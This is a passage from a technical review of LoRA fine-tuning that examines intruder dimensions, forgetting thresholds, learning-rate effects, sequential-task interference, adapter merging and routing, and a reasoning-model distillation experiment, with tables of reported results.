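With α set to twice the rank, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, even when both reached about the same accuracy on the target task. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters at several learning rates on MNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. After five passes through the data, accuracy on MNLI was similar at all the learning rates, but the higher ones produced more intruders and a higher loss on text like RoBERTa's pretraining data. At large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

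Across these runs, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971, where 1 means the two always rise together. For the Llama-2-7B models, it was 0.59. Neither group showed a statistically significant correlation between intruders and target accuracy, so a developer who checks only the target task could easily miss the damage. The 0.971 correlation doesn't prove that intruders cause forgetting, because higher learning rates and longer training increase both, and would do so even if intruders were a harmless by-product.

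The choice of α also affected forgetting much more than accuracy. At rank 64, RoBERTa scored 86.7% on MNLI with α = 8 and 87.2% with α = 128, twice the rank. With α fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders and caused much more forgetting than adapters with α set to twice the rank. High-rank adapters with α = 8 also caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, an experiment covered later.

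A small α therefore does not necessarily keep the update small. At rank 64, α = 8 gives a γ of 0.125 instead of 2, but training can compensate by making A and B larger. High-rank adapters trained with α = 8 also concentrated their strength in fewer directions. A rank-768 adapter had an effective rank (an estimate of how many directions carry most of the strength) below 50, compared with more than 100 when α was twice the rank. A full fine-tuning update had an effective rank above 400.

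In the main RoBERTa experiments, intruders became rarer as rank increased, but lower learning rates could explain much of the decline. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept α times the learning rate constant, so the learning rate at rank 64 was 1/64 of the rate at rank 1.

### Shrinking the intruders

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed their strength after training. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder, with singular value σ, output direction u and input direction v, and replaced the fine-tuned matrix with

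W + γBA + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the intruder, and setting it to 0.3 shrinks the intruder to 30% of its size. Forgetting here means how much fine-tuning increased the loss on pretraining text. The table gives some of the results as percentage changes from the unmodified fine-tuned model.

| Model and training data | λ | Target accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
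| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, programming, rank 64 | 0.3 | −5.0% | −12.7% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

Stronger shrinking reduced the rank-256 mathematics model's forgetting by a third with almost no loss of accuracy, but it lowered the rank-16 model's accuracy by 15%. With milder shrinking (λ = 0.7), no model lost more than 2.7% of its target accuracy, and forgetting fell by between 4.3% and 33.2%.

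As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring original direction of similar strength in the RoBERTa models. This increased forgetting and hurt target accuracy more than shrinking the intruder did. Shrinking a strong direction can therefore harm these models.

The control doesn't rule out the possibility that shrinking an intruder reduces forgetting only because it makes the update smaller. An intruder comes mostly from the adapter, so shrinking it moves the matrix back towards the original, while shrinking an original direction moves the matrix further away. The curvature formula derived earlier predicts that shrinking almost any part of an update will reduce forgetting. A stricter control would shrink some other part of the adapter by the same amount.

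Much of the forgetting also remained. The largest reduction in forgetting in these tests was 52%, in a RoBERTa model trained to spot duplicate questions, with λ = 0.1. Each test shrank only one intruder per matrix, so other intruders may have caused some of what remained.

### How strong an update must be

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for when intruders appear. They multiply a trained adapter by a strength s, so that the matrix becomes W + sγBA. At s = 0 this is the starting model, and at s = 1 it is the model as deployed. They predict that a layer's first intruder appears at

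s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA, so γσ₁(BA) is the strength of the adapter's strongest direction as deployed. The term θ̄ is the strength a new direction needs to become an intruder in that layer. If s* is below 1, the deployed adapter should already contain an intruder.

Suppose θ̄ = 3, γ = 2 and σ₁(BA) = 1. The adapter's strongest direction then has a strength of 2, and s* = 3/2 = 1.5, so the deployed adapter should have no intruder. If the user doubles α without retraining, γ becomes 4 and s* falls to 0.75, so an intruder should appear. Retraining with the larger α might give a different result, because A and B would change.

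The value of θ̄ depends only on the singular values σᵢ of the original matrix. For a square matrix with p of them,

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

The point z₀ lies slightly above the largest singular value. The update can be weaker than the strongest original direction, because the matrix already has some strength along almost any direction and the update adds to it. In an invented matrix with 4,096 singular values, one is 5 and the others are split evenly between 4 and 0. With z₀ 1% above 5, θ̄ is about 2.7, so an update about half as strong as the leading direction is enough. Other singular values close to the largest make φ larger and the threshold lower.

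The formula assumes that the adapter's strongest direction is unrelated to the directions of W. It also depends on the choice of z₀, since φ becomes infinite at σ₁. When Xie and Alanwar moved z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁, θ̄ typically changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in most of their models, slightly more than the factor-of-two error they allow when testing the formula.

### Testing the formula

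Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven models, with ranks of 16 and 256. For each adapted matrix, they varied s across a hundredfold range and recorded where the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the 9,840 matrices. The figure was 81% for six adapters that other people had trained.

Simpler methods came close. Replacing θ̄ with the largest singular value of W, a rule based on a toy example by Shuttleworth and colleagues, predicted the threshold within a factor of two for 71% of the matrices. It also ranked the layers of an adapter slightly better than the formula did (average rank correlation 0.72, compared with 0.66). Giving every layer the median threshold measured for its adapter was within a factor of two for 83%. That method can't be used for prediction because it requires the measurements first, but it shows that a factor of two is a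 lenient standard.

A harder test is to predict which layers have intruders at the deployed strength. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, the formula ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. Xie and Alanwar also combined two versions of the formula, and the combination predicted 98% of thresholds to within a factor of two. They chose this combination after seeing the results for their own adapters, but it reached 99.7% on the six outside adapters.

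Real intruders tended to appear at lower adapter strengths than predicted. The typical predicted threshold was 1.2 times the measured one for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 1.5 times for Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. An adapter with a predicted threshold of 1.5, as in the worked example, could therefore develop an intruder at its deployed strength. Part of the error arises because an adapter has several strong directions, any of which can cross the threshold first, and because its directions are not random relative to W. After correcting for both, the typical measured threshold was 95% of the prediction, up from 80%.

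To see whether the models actually got worse, Xie and Alanwar measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. They tried the following adapters, all trained on mathematics:

- For Llama-3.1-8B at rank 256, the median layer's measured threshold was 1.74. Perplexity was 7.2 as deployed, 13.7 at double strength and 15,562 at four times the strength.
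- For Mistral-7B at rank 256, the median threshold was 0.65, and 91% of the matrices already had intruders as deployed. Perplexity was 9.7 as deployed and 9,092 at double strength.
- For OLMo-2-7B at rank 16, the median threshold was 4.78, and the deployed adapter had no intruders. Perplexity rose only from 6.0 to 7.5, even at four times the strength.

Across 16 adapters, the median threshold had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the strength at which perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the starting model's. Because the thresholds were measured, this correlation is stronger evidence for the link between intruders and forgetting than for the formula. It also doesn't isolate the effect of intruders, because multiplying an adapter by s enlarges everything in it.

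Xie and Alanwar tried to separate the effect of an update's location from that of its size. They strengthened only the layers above their predicted thresholds, then only the layers below, adding the same total amount each time. In Mistral-7B, 221 of the adapter's 224 matrices were above the threshold, which left three for comparison. Perplexity reached 9,340 when the upper group was strengthened and 39 when the lower group was. Qwen2.5-7B had a more even split of 143 to 53, and the difference was much smaller: perplexity rose by 4.20 for the upper group and 2.69 for the lower. Xie and Alanwar consider this difference an underestimate because the added strength pushed some of the lower group over their thresholds.

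### Lowering the strength

The learning rate has a large effect on how many intruders form. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters for Mistral-7B on mathematics at six rates:

| Learning rate | Matrices with an intruder |
|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 3% |
| 0.0001 | 27% |
| 0.0002 | 91% |
| 0.0004 | 93% |
| 0.0008 | 100% |

With the learning rate held at 0.0002, the share rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. This is the opposite of the RoBERTa pattern, in which the learning rate fell as rank increased.

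Dividing α by the square root of the rank instead of the rank itself, as Kalajdzievski recommends, raises γ from 2 to 16 at rank 64 if α stays at 128. This increased the share of matrices with intruders from 66% to 96% in Mistral-7B and from 1% to 66% in Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who switches to the square-root rule without lowering α or the learning rate may therefore get a much stronger update.

Xie and Alanwar used the formula to cap α separately for each layer. For the rank-256 Mistral adapter, the cap reduced the increase in Wikipedia perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting performance on mathematics. But lowering α by the same amount in every layer worked about as well, and halving the learning rate worked slightly better, reducing the increase to 1.12. Halving the rate also raised the GSM8K score from 64.6% to 68.8% and the HellaSwag score from 53.4% to 59.0%, which is still below the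 starting model's 62.6%.

Halving the rate did little for Qwen2.5-7B, which had few intruders to begin with. The increase in perplexity fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and the GSM8K score fell from 83.8% to 83.0%. The formula may therefore be most useful for identifying models whose usual settings are too strong. It requires σ₁(BA), which is unknown until someone has trained an adapter, so Xie and Alanwar estimated it from an earlier run.

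Another approach limits the adapter's singular values during training. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, set the limit from the singular values of the original matrix. When they trained Llama-2-7B on commonsense questions, ordinary LoRA raised its perplexity on books from 6.61 to 11.36, while their method raised it to 8.29. Their method also had higher accuracy on the target task, at 81.0% compared with 77.6%. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses a similar limit and also encourages the update to spread over more directions.

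The learning rate also affects how concentrated an update is. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports training rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics. In supervised fine-tuning, moderate learning rates (0.00005 to 0.0005) spread the update over more directions after about 25 steps, while much lower and higher rates concentrated it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts according to how well they did, concentrated the update at every rate. An intruder needs an update that is both concentrated and strong, and a concentrated update can still be weak.

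### Starting from chosen directions

Some variants of LoRA begin from directions already in the model. They split the original matrix into a frozen part and a part that training can change:

W = W_frozen + B₀A₀

B₀A₀ contains r of the original singular directions with their strengths, so the model's outputs are unchanged at the start of training. PiSSA puts the strongest directions in the adapter, on the theory that they matter most for learning a new task. MiLoRA uses the weakest, on the theory that changing them will disturb the old abilities least.

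In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tested starting points between these extremes. They trained rank-128 adapters for Llama-2-7B on mathematics, using the highest learning rate they could for the comparison. They measured forgetting as the cross-entropy between the starting model's predicted tokens and the fine-tuned model's predictions, so lower values mean less forgetting.

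| Starting directions | Learning rate | Mathematics accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest (PiSSA) | high | 21.3% | 7.23 |
| From 25% of the way down | high | 42.8% | 3.84 |
| From 50% | high | 42.5% | 3.64 |
| From 75% | high | 43.0% | 3.61 |
| Weakest (MiLoRA) | high | 32.0% | 5.00 |
| Strongest (PiSSA) | PiSSA's usual rate | 39.5% | 3.26 |

The middle directions look much better, but the averages for PiSSA and MiLoRA at the high rate are unreliable. Their accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points between runs, and Quercia and colleagues attribute such large variation to runs with exploding gradients. At its usual rate, PiSSA forgot less than any of the middle options but scored about three points lower on mathematics. The results show that middle directions tolerate high learning rates better, but are weaker evidence that these directions forget less in general.

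The results are clearer in the image experiments, where Quercia and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on eleven other image datasets. After training on Caltech101, one of these datasets, the model's ImageNet accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points with PiSSA, 5.8 with MiLoRA, and 3.4 to 4.0 when the adapter started from middle directions. It fell by 15.6 points with ordinary LoRA, more than the 11.7 points with full fine-tuning.

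MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions, but its update can move beyond them because A and B can rotate during training, which may explain its losses. Quercia and colleagues found that training either the strongest or the weakest directions changed the very strongest ones more than training the middle directions did. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study in which MiLoRA's updates also drifted towards the strongest directions. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that PiSSA produced many intruder dimensions in RoBERTa.

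All the adapter methods in the main image comparison used the same learning rate, which may have favoured some of them. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, including PiSSA and MiLoRA, on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Once they had tuned the learning rate for each method, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another. In one set of runs, PiSSA needed a rate about ten times lower than ordinary LoRA did. Of the 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants they reviewed, fewer than 30% had tuned the learning rate. Similarly, He and colleagues found that the advantage of LoRA+, which trains B faster than A, shrank as ordinary LoRA approached its own best rate.

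These comparisons measured performance on the target task, but methods that do equally well there can forget very different amounts. After training on Caltech101, OLoRA, a variant that starts from a different decomposition of W, scored 91.6% on that dataset, about the same as the other methods, but lost 42.9 points on ImageNet.

### Intruders as one route among several

The shrinking experiments make it likely that strong intruders contribute to forgetting. But forgetting can also occur without them, since full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders and often causes more forgetting than LoRA, as it did in Llama-2-7B after training on code. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 400 directions in each matrix of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest new direction in each update typically had less than 1% of the strength needed for an intruder.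 The damage from full fine-tuning must therefore come from something else, such as many small changes that add up.

An adapter can also change a matrix a lot without adding a new direction. When Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates along a matrix's own leading directions, no intruders appeared at any strength. Such an update could still change the model's behaviour by making existing directions far stronger or weaker, and counting intruders would not reveal this. The count is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the model has kept its old abilities, although Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest using it to choose between two models that do equally well on the target task.

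Forgetting can also begin well before most layers have intruders. In a later batch of adapters, Xie and Alanwar found that the perplexity of Gemma-2-9B at rank 16 passed 1.5 times its starting value at only 0.28 times the median threshold. A minority of layers with low thresholds may have caused this early rise, but the median did not reliably predict when that model would get worse.

The size of the largest singular value doesn't fully explain forgetting either. Wi and Park argue that its growth causes forgetting, and limiting it did help in their tests. But their results for ordinary LoRA on RoBERTa don't fit that pattern. An adapter trained to recognise paraphrases had a largest singular value of 3.39, and accuracy on BookCorpus, part of the model's pretraining data, fell from 61.6% to 3.8%. An adapter trained on sentiment had a value of 12.12, but accuracy fell only to 32.4%. This suggests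 that an update's direction mattered more than its peak strength.

Results on rank are also mixed. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that forgetting rises steadily with rank when LoRA uses the Adam optimizer at a fixed learning rate. This fits the growing share of intruders in Mistral-7B, but not the falling counts in RoBERTa. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that rank has almost no effect between 1 and 32 when two tasks change the weights in sufficiently different directions. On real benchmarks, forgetting still varied by 10 to 19% across ranks. According to that paper, forgetting depends mainly on the angle between the directions the tasks use, whether or not any of those directions is an intruder.

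## Several tasks in a row: interference between tasks and negative transfer

Many users fine-tune a model on several tasks in a row and hope that it can still do the earlier ones. Two experiments on small language models gave conflicting results on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning forgets less. In one, LoRA lost the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did at every rank. In the other, LoRA forgot almost nothing, but its scores suggest that it had learned very little. Training on one task or domain can also make a model worse at another, and merging several adapters can damage abilities that the starting model had. Keeping the adapters separate avoids most of these problems, but the system must then send each request to the right adapter.

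### Two sequences with opposite results

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks in turn. In the LoRA runs, they merged the adapter into the model after each task and started a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but accuracy on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. They attribute this to intruder dimensions, the strong new directions described earlier, because LoRA added more of them with each task while full fine-tuning added almost none.

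*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026) found the opposite with BERT-base, a slightly older model of the same kind. Pandey defines forgetting as the drop in a task's accuracy between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence, averaged over all tasks but the last. Over five runs with four tasks, forgetting averaged 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA.

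The two experiments differ in almost every setting:

| | RoBERTa experiment | BERT experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in order | MNLI, QQP, SST-2, SIQA, WinoGrande, FEVER | RTE, MRPC, CoLA, SST-2 |
| Between tasks | Merge the adapter, start a new one | Not reported |
| Classification head | Retrain for each task before testing | Not reported |
| Matrices with adapters | All except the embeddings | Attention queries and values |
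| Ranks | 1 to 64 | 8 |
| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.00015 at rank 8 | 0.00002 |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Passes through each dataset | Up to 5 | 3 |

The classification head is the small final layer that turns the model's internal representation into a label. Pandey's LoRA model had 296,450 trainable parameters, exactly the number in these adapters plus one two-class head. All four tasks have two classes, so they may have shared a head.

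### How much the BERT adapters had learned

Full fine-tuning forgot far more than LoRA over the BERT sequence but still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%.

From these figures, we can calculate the average accuracy just after each task was learned. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the first three tasks and nothing on the last, an average of 14.9 points across all four. Adding this to its final average accuracy gives 79.4%. The same calculation for LoRA gives about 60.0%.

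That is roughly the score of a model that always predicts each task's most common label. That label makes up about 53% of the public validation set for RTE, 68% for MRPC, 69% for CoLA and 51% for SST-2, an average of 60%. Such a model would show no forgetting. LoRA's average accuracy doesn't show how it did on each task, but the adapters had probably learned little that later training could erase.

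The training settings make this plausible. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, although Schulman found that their best rates differ tenfold. The training was also short. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so three passes in batches of 16 take fewer than 500 steps.

When Pandey added two more tasks to the sequence, LoRA's average forgetting was still only 5.6 points, but accuracy on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, fell by 35.8 to 37.5 points. A model that switched from always answering "paraphrase" to always answering "not a paraphrase" would drop 36.8 points, from 68.4% to 31.6%. The large loss may therefore be a change of default answer rather than a loss of skill.

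Pandey also tested elastic weight consolidation, which trains all the weights but penalises changes to those that mattered for earlier tasks. Its final average accuracy was the highest of the three methods, at 67.0%, but it lost 15.5 points to forgetting, so ranking the methods by forgetting alone would put it far behind LoRA.

Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to the fact that it freezes nearly all of the model. In one set of runs, LoRA caused 2.6 points of forgetting, training only the classification head caused 3.1, and training the top two layers caused 14.8. These results fit Pandey's explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that methods that learn little forget little. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so it can't show which is right.

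### What could explain the conflict

The choice of model probably doesn't matter much. Pandey repeated the four-task sequence with RoBERTa-base, and forgetting was 24.2 points with full fine-tuning and 1.7 with LoRA. LoRA's final accuracy was again about 59%.

Merging each adapter into the model before training the next can reduce forgetting, even though it allows a higher-rank change to the weights. After six rank-8 adapters, the total change to a matrix can have rank 48, whereas a single adapter trained on all six tasks in turn never exceeds rank 8. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by teaching a language model 100 small sets of questions and answers, one after another, and then testing it on all of them. Merging after each set and starting a new adapter increased the share of answers the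 model remembered by 5.9 to 20.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset, averaged over runs with and without three other defences against forgetting. With one continuing adapter and none of those defences, the model remembered only 1.2% of the answers. *Merge before Forget* (2025) also reports that continuing to train one adapter did worst among the LoRA methods it tested on Llama-2-7B-chat.

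Merging therefore seems to protect earlier tasks better than continuing with one adapter. Neither comparison included a matching run of full fine-tuning, so LoRA with merging could still do worse than full fine-tuning. Merging was also less effective at preserving the model's original abilities. Accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge fell with every method Zhang and colleagues tested. O-LoRA, which freezes each finished adapter and discourages new ones from using the same directions, preserved substantially more of this accuracy than merging did on two of the three datasets.

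The learning rate is the most likely explanation, although neither experiment varied it within the sequence. In the RoBERTa experiment, LoRA's rate was 15 times that of full fine-tuning at rank 8 and 120 times at rank 1. The researchers had already found that high rates make LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning after a single task. The lowest ranks also had the highest rates, so their faster decline may have little to do with rank. In the BERT experiment, LoRA's rate was probably too low to learn much, so the two results may differ because one experiment used a high rate and the other a low one.

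The classification heads could also contribute, but nobody has tested this in either setup. Retraining the head before each test measures whether the model's internal representation still contains what the task needs. If the tasks share one head, a task can look forgotten because the head has since been trained on another. A shared head would exaggerate forgetting in the BERT experiment, especially for full fine-tuning, which had learned more.

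In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in the order shown below. This newer experiment avoids the problem of heads because its models answer in text, and its adapters clearly learned their tasks. Intent classification is scored by exact match and the other tasks by ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

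| Task | Starting model | LoRA trained on this task only | LoRA after all four | Full fine-tuning after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's intent | 89.7 | 97.8 | 78.6 | 25.9 |
| Question answering | 49.0 | 45.8 | 30.9 | 21.0 |
| Summarising dialogue | 38.2 | 53.5 | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Chatbot response | 29.4 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 42.4 |

LoRA kept much more of the first task than full fine-tuning did. The same was true of Qwen3.5-9B on four other tasks, in both the original and the reversed order. This is better evidence than the BERT result that LoRA can forget less over a sequence. But the LoRA model still ended up worse than the starting model on the first two tasks.

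### Training on the wrong domain

The question-answering row also shows a loss that later tasks didn't cause. An adapter trained only for question answering scored 45.8, below the starting model's 49.0. The training set had 200 simulated examples, while experts wrote the test questions and answers. The two sets also differed in length, formatting and citation style.

Negative transfer between domains was common when Laskar and colleagues trained question-answering adapters for seven Qwen models. Six of the adapted models scored below their starting models, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved from 28.8 to 40.9. Full fine-tuning on the same data scored lower than LoRA for all seven. The main weakness of this evidence is that the metric depends on word overlap with a reference answer. A correct answer can share few words with the reference, so part of the drop may reflect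 a change in style.

Researchers have studied negative transfer since the 1990s, mostly in much smaller models. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) provides a recent example. The researchers trained models to mark other models' answers from 1 to 5 in English, Spanish and Basque, then tested them on FLASK, a benchmark marked by people. GPT models had produced the training data, including the marks. The study used full fine-tuning, so the result does not show how LoRA would have performed.

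The table gives the correlation between the human marks and those of Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Basque. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement on which answers are better and by how much, apart from a consistent difference in scale.

| Model | Language | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | English | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| | Spanish | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| | Basque | 0.21 | 0.31 |
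| 70 billion parameters | English | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| | Spanish | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| | Basque | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Fine-tuning helped the small model and harmed the large one, although it improved both on a test built the same way as the training data. The large model started out better in every language, and without fine-tuning it was still ahead of the fine-tuned small model.

FLASK also scores different qualities of an answer separately. Fine-tuning slightly improved the large model's agreement with people's scores on conciseness, readability and insight, but reduced it on logical correctness, factual accuracy, harmlessness and whether an answer admits uncertainty.

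Zubiaga and colleagues found that the large model gave more top marks after each pass through the data. Adding one mark to every answer would leave the correlation unchanged, so higher marks alone can't explain the drop in correlation. The model must also have become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Different marking conventions may be part of the problem, because GPT models produced the training marks and people produced the test marks. A firm that trains a judge model on synthetic marks would face the same mismatch.

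### One adapter for several tasks

Training on all the tasks at once avoids the forgetting caused by training on them one after another, but the tasks can still interfere with each other. Laskar and colleagues compared one LoRA adapter trained on four tasks with four separate adapters, one per task. They tested seven Qwen models on a set of public tasks and a set of their company's own tasks.

On the public tasks, the separate adapters averaged 0.7 to 3.3 points higher than the shared adapter for all seven models. On the company's tasks, the shared adapter was better for four models and worse for three, with differences of up to 3.2 points. Sharing an adapter therefore lowered scores only slightly on average and sometimes raised them.

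The effects on some individual tasks were larger than the averages. On summarising dialogue, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 49.3 with a separate adapter and 36.0 with the shared one, about the same as the starting model's 36.2. On classifying the outcome of a call, the same model scored 42.9 with a separate adapter and 58.1 with the shared one. On question answering, the shared adapter scored lower than the separate one for six models and the same for the seventh. Most of the separate adapters already scored below their starting models on this task, so adding the other tasks made an existing loss worse.

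### Merging adapters after training

People can also train adapters separately and add them to the same model. The curvature formula from the discussion of learning rates shows how this can go wrong. If two adapters change the weights by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the damage from using both is approximately

½Δ₁ᵀHΔ₁ + ½Δ₂ᵀHΔ₂ + Δ₁ᵀHΔ₂

The first two terms are the damage each adapter does alone, and the last comes from combining them. In the earlier example, moving the weights by 0.1 in a steep direction raised the loss by 0.5. Two adapters that each do this together move the weights by 0.2 and raise the loss by 2. If they move the weights in opposite directions, the damage cancels, but so does whatever the adapters learned along that direction.

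*Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) compares several ways of combining four public adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The adapters are for mathematics, programming, general language and medicine. The scores are percentages.

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7 | 62.8 |
| Add all four | 60.3 | 44.5 |
| Add all four at half strength | 70.5 | 56.1 |
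| TIES (drop small changes, resolve opposite signs) | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| DARE (drop random changes, enlarge the rest) | 62.2 | 45.7 |

Adding all four adapters at full strength lowered the programming score by 18 points, even though one of them was for programming. Adding them at half strength removed nearly all of the loss in mathematics and more than half of the loss in programming. This fits the formula, which predicts about a quarter as much loss at half strength as at full strength.

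However, the adapters helped little even before merging. Aharon and colleagues tested single adapters in six adapter-benchmark pairings. Only one pairing showed a clear gain, of one point, and three showed losses. Some of the damage therefore came from individual adapters, and the good results at half strength mainly show that the merged model kept the original model's abilities. They provide little evidence about whether merging can combine several useful skills.

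A faulty adapter can also make merging look worse than it is. One adapter was trained on Llama 3, but its publisher had listed it for Llama 3.1. In a controlled comparison, including it increased the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points. In a random sample of 80 public adapters, only 7.5% both matched their declared starting model and changed it by more than a trivial amount.

Merging adapters tends to lose some accuracy even when each adapter works well on its own task. Several merging methods in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) retained, on average, about 93% of the accuracy that separate adapters had on their own tasks. *CT-Merging* (2026) warns that such averages can hide a much larger loss on one task. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) trained LoRA adapters for an image classifier on eight tasks for up to 2,048 steps. Beyond a certain point, more training lowered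 accuracy after merging, though less so at high rank. The adapter that does best alone may therefore be a poor choice for merging.

Laskar and colleagues also found that, in customer support, merging separately trained models with TIES worked less well than training one model on all the tasks. Merging four models instead of three did not improve the average.

### Keeping adapters separate

If each task has its own adapter, the model for task i uses W + γᵢBᵢAᵢ, and every adapter starts from the same frozen W. Training a new adapter can't change the earlier ones, so scores on earlier tasks stay the same. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate over repeatedly merging them. This stops damage from accumulating across tasks, but it doesn't undo the damage that a single adapter causes.

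The main drawback of separate adapters is that the system must choose one for each request, and a wrong choice can lower quality sharply. Laskar and colleagues found that a fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 on summarising dialogue when trained for that task, and 14.4 when trained only to write chatbot responses. One model trained on all four tasks scored 52.6. At these scores, sending just over 1% of summarising requests to the chatbot model would cancel the specialist's 0.4-point advantage over the model trained on all four tasks.

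Routing by an adapter's label may not be reliable either. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that the ability an adapter improves most can differ from the one it was trained to improve.

When each task has its own adapter, that adapter also gets no benefit from the other tasks' data. This may be why the shared adapter did better for some models on the company's tasks. *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) argues that designers of LoRA methods have put too much effort into isolating tasks, and reports strong results from a design that averages several B matrices instead of routing between them. Requests that need two skills at once are also difficult, because loading both adapters brings back the interference that separation was meant to prevent.

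*LoRA on the Go* (2025) describes a method that selects 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance. About 16% of the pairs of selected adapters pushed the model's internal activity in opposing directions. Performance remained stable across the benchmarks, so some conflict between adapters is tolerable when their weights change with each input.

Reducing an adapter's strength can limit the harm from routing mistakes. Laskar and colleagues averaged fully fine-tuned models with their starting model, which is equivalent to multiplying the update by a number below 1. With LoRA, lowering γ does the same. A version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to classify the outcomes of calls scored 84.4 on that task, but only 3.6 on listing the follow-up actions from a call. At a fifth of the update's strength, it scored 77.8 on classifying outcomes and 46.7 on listing follow-up actions.

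## A reasoning model trained on another model's solutions becomes worse at programming

Training a model on a stronger model's solutions can lower its score on the same kind of task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, found this when training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on programming solutions by a larger model. Full fine-tuning cut its score on one benchmark by more than half, and LoRA lowered it further. They attribute the decline to the difference in writing style between the two models. Their experiments give this explanation some support for full fine-tuning, but provide much less evidence about why LoRA did worse.

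### The programming experiment

Qwen3-8B was the student in this experiment, meaning it learned from another model's text. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out its working at length, trying and checking ideas, before it answers. It had already been trained extensively in programming, so it had skills to lose. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 15 times as many parameters.

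Huang and colleagues took 80,000 programming-contest questions, about 37,000 of them distinct, from public collections and discarded the existing solutions. The teacher wrote new ones, including the working, and the student trained on them for nine passes at a learning rate of 0.00005. The researchers then measured the percentage of problems the student solved in one attempt on two editions of LiveCodeBench, which collects recent contest problems, and on two harder sets, LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench. They also tried several other ways of producing the training solutions, including their own method, TESSY.

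| Training solutions | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Teacher's | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Student's, best of five chosen by teacher | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Student's, written with teacher's answer in view | 51.5 | 43.4 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Student's working, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 33.1 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
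| Teacher's working, student's final answer | 47.9 | 43.4 | 24.4 | 12.5 |
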